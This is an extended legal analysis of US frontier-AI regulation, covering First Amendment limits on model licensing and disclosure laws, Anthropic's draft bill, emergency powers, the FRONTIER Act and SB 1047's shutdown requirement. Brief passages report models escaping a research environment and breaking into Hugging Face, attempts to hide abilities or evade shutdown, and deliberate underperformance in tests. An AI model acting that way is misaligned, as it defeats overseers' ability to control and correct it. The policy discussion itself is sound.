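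The Cato Institute had a related fear that, under a 2026 House draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, aggressive auditors and official "voluntary" standards would push developers to narrow the range of lawful speech their models produced. Cato asked for content-neutral duties that suppressed nothing beyond a short list of catastrophic harms. Salib and colleagues believe SB 1047 already roughly fit that description. The two sides therefore agree more about what a lawful rule would look like than about whether officials would stay within it.

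If a court found a licensing law content-based, the government would probably lose, but some precedents could help it. Mark and Scher cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on fundraising by candidates for judge and said that narrow tailoring need not be perfect. They rely most on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let the government ban training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that either planned an imminent attack on the United States. On their reading, preventing a model from helping someone make a biological weapon could be a compelling interest even before any attack happens. They think courts might find the loss of human control over AI too abstract.

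*Holder* supports the claim that the government's interest is important more strongly than it supports a licence. The law in that case punished people who gave forbidden help, but did not require everyone who wanted to teach law or negotiation to apply to an official first. A developer could accept that the government may act against help with weapons and still object to licensing models whose answers are almost all harmless.

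### How officials must decide

A licensing law can violate the First Amendment because its procedure is unfair, even if the government has a good reason for licensing. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a Baltimore cinema owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure put too much of the burden on the exhibitor.

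Under *Freedman*, a film censor must decide within a short, fixed period. To stop a film, the government must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint in the meantime must be brief, and the court must rule promptly. Without these rules, an exhibitor might give up on a lawful film because fighting for it would take too long.

The standards for the decision come from cases such as *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988). The mayor of Lakewood, Ohio, could grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper racks on public property, and could attach any terms he considered necessary and reasonable. The Supreme Court struck down this power without asking whether the mayor had abused it. A newspaper that needed his approval every year might soften its criticism of him, and it could rarely prove in court that he had refused a permit out of hostility. The Court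 saw little such danger in ordinary building permits, because they have no close connection to expression.

Later decisions relaxed *Freedman* for licences that do not depend on content. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about a licence for sexually oriented businesses, three justices in the controlling opinion would have left it to the applicant to bring the lawsuit. They reasoned that the city was not judging anything the businesses showed, and that a business has a strong incentive to go to court over a licence it needs to operate. But they still required a firm deadline. Dallas gave its police chief 30 days but let inspectors delay an application indefinitely, which was enough to make the scheme unconstitutional.

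The Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large events in public parks, and held that a content-neutral permit system does not need *Freedman*'s procedure. It still required standards definite enough to guide the official and let a judge review the decision, so Mark and Scher go a little too far in concluding that a content-neutral AI licence could do without procedural safeguards.

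### The two bills under these tests

The RAAIA and SB 1047 differ at almost every step. The table uses the August text of SB 1047.

| Question | RAAIA | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Did release need an official's approval? | Yes, for high-concern models | No |
| What was the standard? | Scores on rubrics with no passing mark, including one for reputation | No "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm |
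| How soon did officials have to decide? | 60 days, with allowance for a shortage of staff | No decision to wait for |
| Who had to go to court? | The developer, after an appeal within the agency | The attorney general |
| What could a developer do meanwhile? | Wait | Release the model and risk a penalty |
| Source | Mowshowitz | FastDemocracy |

If releasing weights is protected expression, Duffield was right to call the RAAIA a prior restraint. The RAAIA's weakest point is its licensing standard. Lakewood's mayor could add any terms he thought reasonable, and the RAAIA's agency could require precautions from an open-ended category. Scoring an applicant's reputation is worse, because the agency could treat a developer's public criticism of it as part of that reputation. A company would also need the agency's approval repeatedly as it changed its models, much as a newspaper in Lakewood had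 to apply to the mayor again each year.

The 60-day limit is easier to defend, since testing a model takes longer than watching a film. But when the Supreme Court set time limits in 1971 for customs officers who seized imported pictures as obscene, it gave them 14 days to start a case and 60 more to get a trial court's ruling. An applicant refused under the RAAIA after 60 days would still have faced an internal appeal and then a lawsuit. The allowance for missing staff also resembles the open-ended inspections in Dallas, because an agency could block a model for months by not reviewing it.

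At least one supporter, Jules Robins, praised the bill for the feature that the Court condemned in *Freedman*. In comments that Mowshowitz published, Robins approved of the fact that disagreement led to no permit. That makes sense if the worst mistake is approving a dangerous model, as Mowshowitz also believed. First Amendment law usually treats wrongly stopping a publication as the worst mistake, which is why the burden of going to court matters so much.

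A court that considered the RAAIA content-neutral might accept its rule that the applicant must sue, but the reputation factor would still be open to challenge under *Thomas*. Congress could have repaired most of these defects without giving up licensing by deleting the reputation factor, publishing passing marks, setting a deadline after which an application succeeded automatically, and requiring the agency to defend each refusal in court. Duffield's phrase "abjectly unconstitutional" fits the bill's procedure better than it fits the general idea of a permit.

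Chamber of Progress had a much weaker case when it called SB 1047 a prior restraint and predicted a First Amendment challenge. The final bill had no approval step, and only the June amendments, which included an auditor's certificate, came close to a licence. The threat of a large penalty might persuade a cautious company to hold back a safe model, but the same is true of libel law, which courts do not treat as a licensing requirement for publishing. Vagueness is a separate objection, based on the rule that people must be able to tell what a law forbids.

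The bill's injunctions raise a more serious question, because an order forbidding the release of a set of weights would be a prior restraint in the classic sense. A developer could cite the Pentagon Papers case against such an order, and the attorney general seeking it would cite *Corley*, where the judges upheld an order against posting a program because of what it could do. The state would at least have had to start the case and prove it to a judge, as *Freedman* requires.

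### How much depends on the status of weights

If a court held that weights are neither speech nor a tool closely tied to speech, these tests would not apply. A licence to release a model would be like a licence to sell a drug, and the government would need only a rational basis for requiring it. The RAAIA's reputation factor might still be unfair or irrational, but a developer would have to challenge it under administrative law or due process.

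A ruling that weights are not speech would not always produce that result. The racks in Lakewood were metal boxes, but the Court protected them because newspapers used them to reach readers. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on ink and paper for a similar reason. Salib and colleagues themselves describe models as tools for composing and transmitting expression, which makes them more like newspaper racks than buildings. Developers could use that description to attack the RAAIA's open standards even if they conceded that no human wrote the weights.

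Much of what people do with models expresses nothing, so a licensing official would usually have little reason to care about people's opinions. The connection to expression is strongest for a general chatbot and weakest for a model that predicts the shapes of molecules. A court might therefore allow a licensing system for the molecular model but reject the same system for the chatbot.

SB 1047 depends less on this question than the RAAIA does. It would survive a First Amendment challenge if weights were not speech, and would probably survive if they were tools or a mixture of expression and function. It would be at serious risk only if a court treated weights as fully protected speech and the ban on risky releases as a content-based rule. The RAAIA could lose under any ruling that the First Amendment applies.

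### Other grounds for a lawsuit

Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will protect models strongly, because drafting a law carefully is less of a burden than having it struck down. They also warn of legal challenges unrelated to speech. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In their view, no existing agency has that authority over the general capabilities of AI models, so a president could not create a licence by executive order alone.

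Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of the statute it administers. CAIP's bill addressed the need for clear authority from Congress by naming the permits and the agency in its text. But it left many definitions to be updated, so it was more exposed to disputes over how broadly the agency could interpret them. Agencies must also give evidence for the standards they choose, apply them consistently and explain why a particular model failed, which is hard when the tests go out of date within months.

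The paper finds another gap in the law of due process, which entitles people to fair procedures before the government takes away a legal interest. A licensing statute should specify when a developer acquires such an interest in its model. Otherwise, a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training will argue that it acquired the interest long before it applied for permission to release the model.

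### Compelled disclosure

Reporting duties need separate treatment because they make a company speak instead of stopping it from speaking. They have mattered more since the veto of SB 1047, as California and New York have turned to laws that mainly require disclosure. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts use three standards for such laws and that the choice of standard often decides the case.

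A law that tells someone what to discuss is content-based, so courts start with strict scrutiny. For commercial speech, such as advertising, they apply the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test is the easiest for the government to meet. It allows the government to require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

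Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. Since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down required notices at anti-abortion pregnancy centres, companies have argued that the disclosures required of them also concern controversial subjects. Sokhansanj and Arnold show that the results have been uneven. The Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones in 2019, but courts have since rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger.

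The most threatening precedent for AI reporting laws is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report to the state on how they handled hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. X sued, and the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked those requirements. The court suggested that the state could make companies disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies, but could not make them explain how they handled politically fraught categories of content that the state had chosen. In another case, it blocked a requirement that companies report on the risks their online services posed to children, because they would have had to give opinions on which content was harmful.

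Under these decisions, requiring a developer to publish its existing safety protocol looks safer than requiring it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The protocol describes the developer's own policy, whereas the estimate is an opinion on a question that divides experts. The annual certificate in the June version of SB 1047 would have been vulnerable for this reason, because it had to assess how likely the safety protocol was to fail. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require companies to say something about catastrophic risk, so they are partly exposed to the same objection.

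The state could answer that those earlier laws made companies judge other people's speech, whereas an AI developer is reporting on a product it built. A developer's estimate of whether its model can help with a cyberattack is closer to an engineer's report than to a definition of hate speech. That is a good reason to distinguish the cases, but the decisions on cancer warnings show that courts sometimes treat purely scientific disputes as controversial.

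xAI, Musk's AI company, has brought an early test. It sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help customers compare models, but he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the easier *Zauderer* test. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

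Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to connect each disclosure to a product, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. This advice is awkward for safety laws because the public may learn most from a developer's honest judgement of its own risks. It also means that a disclosure law can be harder to defend constitutionally than a ban. A law that makes a company publish its opinion about catastrophe could face strict scrutiny, while a ban on releasing certain dangerous files might face only intermediate scrutiny.

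### Making the government go to court first

A different approach is to let developers release models unless the government persuades a judge to stop them. Anthropic circulated a draft bill of this kind in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how it would work. The Commerce Department would petition a federal court and make a detailed case that a model was dangerous, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

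Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, a court could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). SB 1047's damage threshold was half that amount, and its ban on release did not require the danger to be imminent.

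The draft gives a developer all the procedural protections that *Freedman* requires. The government has to sue and prove its case, and an official's dislike of a company has no legal effect until a judge has examined the evidence. Fear of retaliation made the RAAIA's reputation factor so objectionable, and developers would have much less reason for that fear under this draft. Hashim, who dislikes the draft, sees it as the work of a company that a capricious administration had already targeted.

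The draft also goes well beyond what the Constitution seems to require. *TikTok* and *Holder* both let judges give weight to the government's predictions about national security, but the draft forbids judges from doing so. Neither case required an imminent disaster. An imminence requirement is particularly unsuitable for open weights. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that would help a small group make a pathogen after a year of laboratory work. A judge could accept the government's whole case and still find that the threat was not imminent. By the time the threat became imminent, thousands of people might have copies of the model.

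Safety advocates attacked the draft for related reasons. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, said it made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it would require the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of releasing it. Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, which would rule out an injunction like the one in SB 1047. Calvin concluded that it would probably be harder to get an order against a model under the draft than under existing law. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, though Hashim thought it should have done so without a public backlash.

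Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee the outside organisations that evaluate developers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Licensing evaluators is easier to defend than licensing models, because an evaluator sells a professional service. But it would not remove Cato's worry that official standards, passed down through the evaluators, might affect what models will write.

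Congress could adopt the procedure in Anthropic's draft without its demanding threshold. For example, a law could require developers to give notice before releasing the most capable models, hold each release for a short fixed period, and let it proceed unless the government sued in that time. The judge could then ask whether the model posed a serious risk of a listed catastrophe, giving some deference to expert evidence and not requiring the risk to be imminent. *Freedman* allows a brief pause of this kind while a court decides. Officials would have to justify stopping a release to a judge, but developers would still object that the pause was a restraint, and some safety advocates would think a few weeks too short to test a model properly.

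## Emergency powers over AI companies

Permits and certifications control a model before its release, so they do little if officials learn that a model in use is helping someone build a weapon or that a training run has suddenly gone badly wrong. The RAAIA therefore gave the president and the Administrator separate emergency powers, which Chilson called "dictatorial".

### How a RAAIA emergency would have worked

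On Mowshowitz's reading, the president could declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk. The declaration could last up to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. During the emergency, the president could suspend permits, stop activities related to frontier AI, require safety precautions, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. The list ended with "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator thought necessary against an imminent major security risk.

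Some of these measures are far more drastic than others. A general moratorium stops every frontier developer, including those whose models raise no concern, rather than just the one company whose permit is suspended. The government can return weights it has seized, but according to Chilson in Reason, the Administrator could also destroy hardware and software. A company that lost its only copy of a model would have to pay for the whole training run again.

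The Administrator would have enforced the orders, and could have called on the FBI and the marshals and directed other federal law enforcement officers. Chilson quoted provisions for guards "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities" and "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment". Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power would have committed a felony under the bill.

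Chilson also objected that the Administrator could subpoena witnesses, compel testimony and conduct raids, even for "proactive" investigations. He listed these powers alongside the emergency ones but did not say they depended on an emergency, so the agency could probably use them without one. Many federal agencies can issue subpoenas, but a raid on private premises normally needs a judge's warrant, and a statute cannot remove that requirement.

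Chilson and Mowshowitz agree that seizures would have required a declaration by the president. The most forceful measures would therefore have depended on an elected official, though the Administrator would have had wide latitude in carrying them out.

CAIP kept emergency powers in its 2025 bill, the RAIA, but added compensation for innocent parties (Center for AI Policy). This was an improvement because government lawyers could otherwise cite *United States v. Caltex* (1952) to avoid paying a developer whose machines officials had destroyed in an emergency. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but the Supreme Court held in that case that the army owed nothing for oil terminals it had destroyed in Manila to keep them from the Japanese. People would still dispute who counts as "innocent" under the RAIA, since a company may have taken every reasonable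 precaution with a model that turned out to be dangerous.

### Two months, six months or a year

The three people who wrote about the length of a RAAIA emergency gave three different figures.

| | Chilson | Green-Lowe | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the Administrator could act alone | Six months | Two months | Not mentioned |
| Effect of the president's decision | Allows seizures and guards | Keeps the powers from lapsing | Starts an emergency of up to a year |
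| Role of Congress | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Must approve anything over a year |
| Source | Reason | Green-Lowe | Mowshowitz |

None of them quoted the clause that set the time limits. Green-Lowe's and Mowshowitz's accounts are consistent. Together, they indicate that the Administrator could have acted at once, that the order would have lapsed after two months unless the president approved it, and that an emergency with the president's backing could have lasted a year. Mowshowitz did not mention any power the Administrator could use alone, but he covered the whole section in a few sentences.

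Chilson and Green-Lowe cannot both be right about the same text. Perhaps an order could last six months in total, and Chilson missed a requirement for the president to approve it partway through. Or they may have read different drafts. CAIP's web page presenting the bill is dated four weeks before the public announcement, and at least one clause suggests that the bill's sections were rearranged. The clause, which Mowshowitz quoted, refers to the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but he found those powers in section 16, and section 11 dealt with appeals.

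Two months is the more likely figure. Green-Lowe ran the organisation that wrote the bill, and he was correcting a number that any reader could check. But he overstated the exemption for weather models in the same letter, so his correction is not conclusive.

His correction also left much of Chilson's complaint unanswered. He did not deny that the Administrator could act before the president approved, or that an order could cover the whole frontier industry. He defended the two months as "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies". By his account, one appointed official could have shut down a field of research for about 60 days.

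### The governor's powers under SB 1047

Chilson wrote in Reason that SB 1047 would give "additional emergency authorities" to California's governor, but the bill's text of 5 June 2024 on FastDemocracy did not do so. It required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on which AI safety events would probably count as a state of emergency under existing law, and on what the governor could order after proclaiming one. The Division also had to appoint a committee to advise the governor on when a proclamation might be necessary. Under the bill, the guidance "shall not limit, modify, or restrict the authority of the Governor in any way".

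California's Emergency Services Act already lets a governor proclaim an emergency when disaster or extreme peril threatens people or property. The governor can then use all of the state's police power in the affected area and commandeer private property. If an AI model were disabling hospitals across the state, a governor could act without SB 1047.

A better version of Chilson's objection is that official advice makes a power easier to use. A governor who closed a data centre could tell a judge that a state office had listed this kind of event in advance. But the list could also have restrained a governor, who would have had to explain why an event not on it justified a proclamation.

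Under the June text, only a judge could order a company to delete a model and its weights. A judge could do so if the attorney general sued over a violation, but only in response to death, injury, theft, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. Judges could not order deletion for violations before 2026.

The Division disappeared from the bill in August. California's later law, SB 53, gives the state's Office of Emergency Services the more modest job of setting up ways for developers to report critical safety incidents and their assessments of catastrophic risk (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The reporting duty does not let the office order a company to do anything.

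### Whether a president needs such powers

Mowshowitz defended the RAAIA's emergency section by asking whether its critics would expect a president to ask Congress for a law after deciding that an AI system posed an imminent threat to the country. He thought it "rather insane" that a president might have no power to tell a frontier project to shut down temporarily.

Senate bill S. 5616 included a finding that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier AI (U.S. Congress). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that even if private companies eventually take over most safety checks, the government must always be able to act when they fail.

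The argument for letting officials act without first going to court is strong when hours count, as they might if a model were copying itself across the internet. It is weaker for slower dangers, because the government would need much less than two months to find a judge. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, and the order can last 14 days. The argument therefore depends on emergencies that are too fast even for this procedure.

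Critics of emergency powers fear that the powers will outlast the emergency. In November 1979, President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have kept the emergency in force for more than four decades. California's Covid-19 emergency lasted from March 2020 to the end of February 2023.

A related worry is that having emergency powers will lead officials to declare emergencies. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the decision, suspected that the Constitution's framers had thought emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

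Mowshowitz accepted this danger. He wrote that he hated states of emergency, and that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency would create one. But he expected any president who faced a serious threat to act regardless, and he preferred to acknowledge this openly in law. One of his readers wondered whether the government would fire missiles at Google's data centres and argue about the legality afterwards.

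He relied on elections to check the power. Elections protect a single company poorly, since voters are unlikely to choose a president based on a two-month order against a developer they have barely heard of, and a president in a second term will not face voters again.

Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, proposes a stricter standard in its *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2024), a model bill for state and local officials. The bill would require emergency measures to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public health or safety purpose, and courts to review them quickly. Statewide orders that infringe constitutional rights would expire after a short period unless the legislature ratified them.

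The RAAIA would do badly by this standard. A general moratorium is narrow only if every frontier model is dangerous, and a year is a long time to wait for a vote in Congress. However, the bill did require that vote, which federal emergency law does not.

### What existing law already allows

Since the steel case, a president who wants to close a company has needed a statute that permits it. Four federal laws come up most often.

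The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the rules for declaring an emergency but does not itself give the president any power over companies. A declaration activates powers in other laws, more than a hundred of them, and the president has to name the ones being used. The declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, which doesn't require Congress. Congress can pass a joint resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. If Mowshowitz described the RAAIA correctly, its emergencies would have ended after a year unless Congress acted. None of the three accounts mentions whether the president could then have declared a new one on the same grounds.

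The law that presidents most often use after declaring a national emergency is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets them block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. It mostly doesn't cover an American company that trains a dangerous model in Texas for American customers. The act also exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a developer could try the same argument about publishing model weights.

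The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and direct materials toward national defense. It also lets the government demand information from companies. In October 2023, President Biden used that power in an executive order requiring AI developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president might try to use the act to divert chips from a company, but that would be a strange use of a law meant to increase production.

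Export controls are the most useful of the four for stopping a model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers software and technology as well as goods, and the president can use it without declaring an emergency. Under the Commerce Department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The act also exempts the department from most of the usual public-notice requirements and from the usual form of court review. Bernstein and Junger challenged predecessors of these controls in the 1990s.

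Export law applies less clearly to a chatbot. A customer who types questions into a model on the developer's servers never receives the weights or the code. The government would have to argue that access to the model's answers was itself an export of technology.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model in April, and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed officials. James reports in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* that Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it could not check nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

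The government had therefore shut down two leading AI products for 18 days without a licensing law, a declared emergency or a court order. The order formally restricted only foreigners, but it led to a general shutdown because of a weakness in how Anthropic identified its customers. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans. The controls also applied to access to the models, so they would not have stopped a dangerous training run inside a company.

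Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the result a de facto licensing regime. Bullock, who works on AI law and supports federal safety rules, took no position on whether the order was wise, which depended on how serious the underlying vulnerability was, but objected to the method. The government seemed to have been caught by surprise, used powers designed for other purposes and of doubtful legality, and gave Anthropic no due process.

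By August, two months later, the practice had apparently become routine. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group was campaigning for legislation, so it had a reason to describe the existing arrangement as arbitrary. But it also supports strong government powers over AI and had no obvious reason to invent a complaint about their use.

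Both sides of the 2024 argument can point to this episode. Mowshowitz had guessed that the government already had the power to stop an AI project in practice, and he disliked the idea of using it under another name. That is close to what happened. Chilson had objected to "unchecked emergency powers", and officials issued an order that cut off every American customer without first having to persuade a judge. The episode also suggests that rejecting the RAAIA would not leave AI companies free from emergency orders.

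### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft before the order against Anthropic. Bullock's list of the draft's main provisions on catastrophic risk includes no emergency power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July, has a long section on an emergency power.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must happen in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human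 oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere.

The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons.

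If the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on that last day, the secretary has until 10 April to decide. At the hearing the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, though an officer the secretary chooses may preside. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. If the secretary issues a final order that day, it runs for another 90 days, to 14 July. The secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding on the current facts.

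The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. After three renewals, the model could have been out of use for 405 days (45 + 4 × 90) without a vote in Congress or the president's approval. According to Mowshowitz, the RAAIA required a vote in Congress for anything longer than a year, so the FRONTIER Act would allow a longer shutdown without a vote.

In other respects it is much narrower. The secretary must name a developer and a model in each order, so could not close the whole industry with a single order. The bill does not mention seizing hardware, destroying weights or posting guards. The secretary must also state in each order what would end it, and lift any part that the danger no longer justifies. Congress would get a copy within three days. Final orders would be public, apart from sensitive details, and defying an order could lead to fines or prison.

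Developers would have the least protection while an order was provisional. No court could review the order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the emergency section itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, was unconstitutional. It is doubtful whether this exception would help a developer who accepted the law but argued that a particular order suppressed its speech. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions review by a federal court in Washington but leaves out the bar on reviewing provisional orders.

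The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could impose an order for that long and withdraw it before a judge could examine the evidence. The company would at least have a right to know the preliminary reasons, an improvement on what happened in June 2026, but the Act would still fall short of the Pacific Legal Foundation's standard of fast court review.

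The bill would also make its emergency section the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other action taken for that reason. Courts would give such a clause weight because Jackson wrote in the steel case that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

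But the clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials could repeat the June order and say they were keeping a useful technology from foreign rivals, without claiming that a catastrophe was near. A developer would then have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext, and judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

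The Secretary of Commerce, who would hold the power, could also leave it unused. Bullock noted in July that the secretary at the time, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Under the bill, an outside auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers would have to report it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act on the report.

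Another July bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX), sets a lower threshold. They introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models built with at least $100 million of computing power (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*). The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to intervene, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the Secretary of Commerce. The triggers include 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, and a model's attempt to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action bipartisan House bill*).

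The two bills would treat an incident like OpenAI's differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but the government could "still only act on large events", according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a loss of control could be enough for an emergency order.

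That would let the government step in before a disaster, but it would also let officials step in much more often. Researchers have already found models deliberately underperforming in laboratory tests. If every such case counted as an attempt to hide abilities, the Secretary of Homeland Security would usually have grounds for an order against a company the administration disliked.

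## The shutdown requirement and open-weight models

Before developers could start training a covered model, SB 1047 required them to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. Opponents called this a kill switch, as did the California Senate Judiciary Committee in its April 2024 analysis. Many opponents thought it would end open-weight AI near the frontier, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

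### What people meant by "kill switch"

The phrase ran together a duty on developers, a duty on cloud companies and a power of the courts.

The developer had to be able to shut down its model promptly and to describe in its safety protocol when it would do so. State officials could not shut the model down themselves. Until the Assembly committee's amendments in late June, a developer that certified its model as safe did not need a shutdown capability.

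If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the bill required the cloud company to have procedures for fully shutting that customer down "in the event of an emergency". The requirement applied to operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. The early texts did not define an emergency or say who could declare one.

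The June amendments dropped the word "emergency". The final version on FastDemocracy required the operator to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models it controlled. This wording made clearer what the operator had to stop, but it also covered the customer's other models, including harmless ones. An operator that broke the cloud rules risked a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

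Only a court could order a developer to shut a model down or delete its weights. From the start, a judge could order deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That condition was in the paragraph on injunctions and deletion and did not apply to the next paragraph, which let a court order a full shutdown. The Senate committee and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection both described it as if it covered shutdown orders too.

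The revision of 5 June, also on FastDemocracy, did not close this gap. For violations before 2026, it barred judges from shutting down a model that posed no imminent threat, which implies that they could do so for later violations. In principle, a judge could have shut down a harmless model because its developer had neglected paperwork. That was a stronger reason for concern about state power than the developer's own ability to shut down the model.

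The final text did not mention shutdown or deletion orders. Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He noted that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Judges could still have stopped a model, because the final text allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", but they would have had to apply that test.

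### Which copies a full shutdown covered

Legislators rewrote the definition of a full shutdown three times.

| Version | What had to stop | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | All copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | California Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 5 June | All copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under some standard licences | FastDemocracy |
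| Late June | Any of: training, "a covered model", and derivatives controlled by a developer | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| August | All of: training, and models and derivatives controlled by a developer | FastDemocracy |

The February wording was ambiguous because of the phrase "a person", which the bill defined to include almost any individual, company or private organisation. If the phrase meant anyone, a developer had to be able to stop every copy of the model, but if it meant whoever was carrying out the shutdown, the developer only had to be able to stop its own copies.

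Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that he had always believed the bill intended the narrower meaning. The text gives him some support, since it specified that the shutdown included computers "remotely provided by agreement", such as rented servers. Adding these would be unnecessary if every computer in the world already counted. Still, a company about to spend $100 million on training would not want to rely on that inference.

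The 5 June revision named the developer and the cluster operator instead. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. Typical open licences fit this description because they offer everyone the same terms. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", with some justification. Chatbot users usually accept standard terms too, so a literal reading might have excluded the systems that developers can switch off most easily.

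The Assembly committee replaced this wording with a short list of what a full shutdown would stop. It wanted developers to be able to put the switch in the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of in the model itself. The new wording had two flaws of its own. A full shutdown meant stopping "any" item on the list, so halting a training run would have been enough even if the finished model kept running elsewhere. The list also included "a covered model" without specifying whose. The final text fixed both flaws and required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

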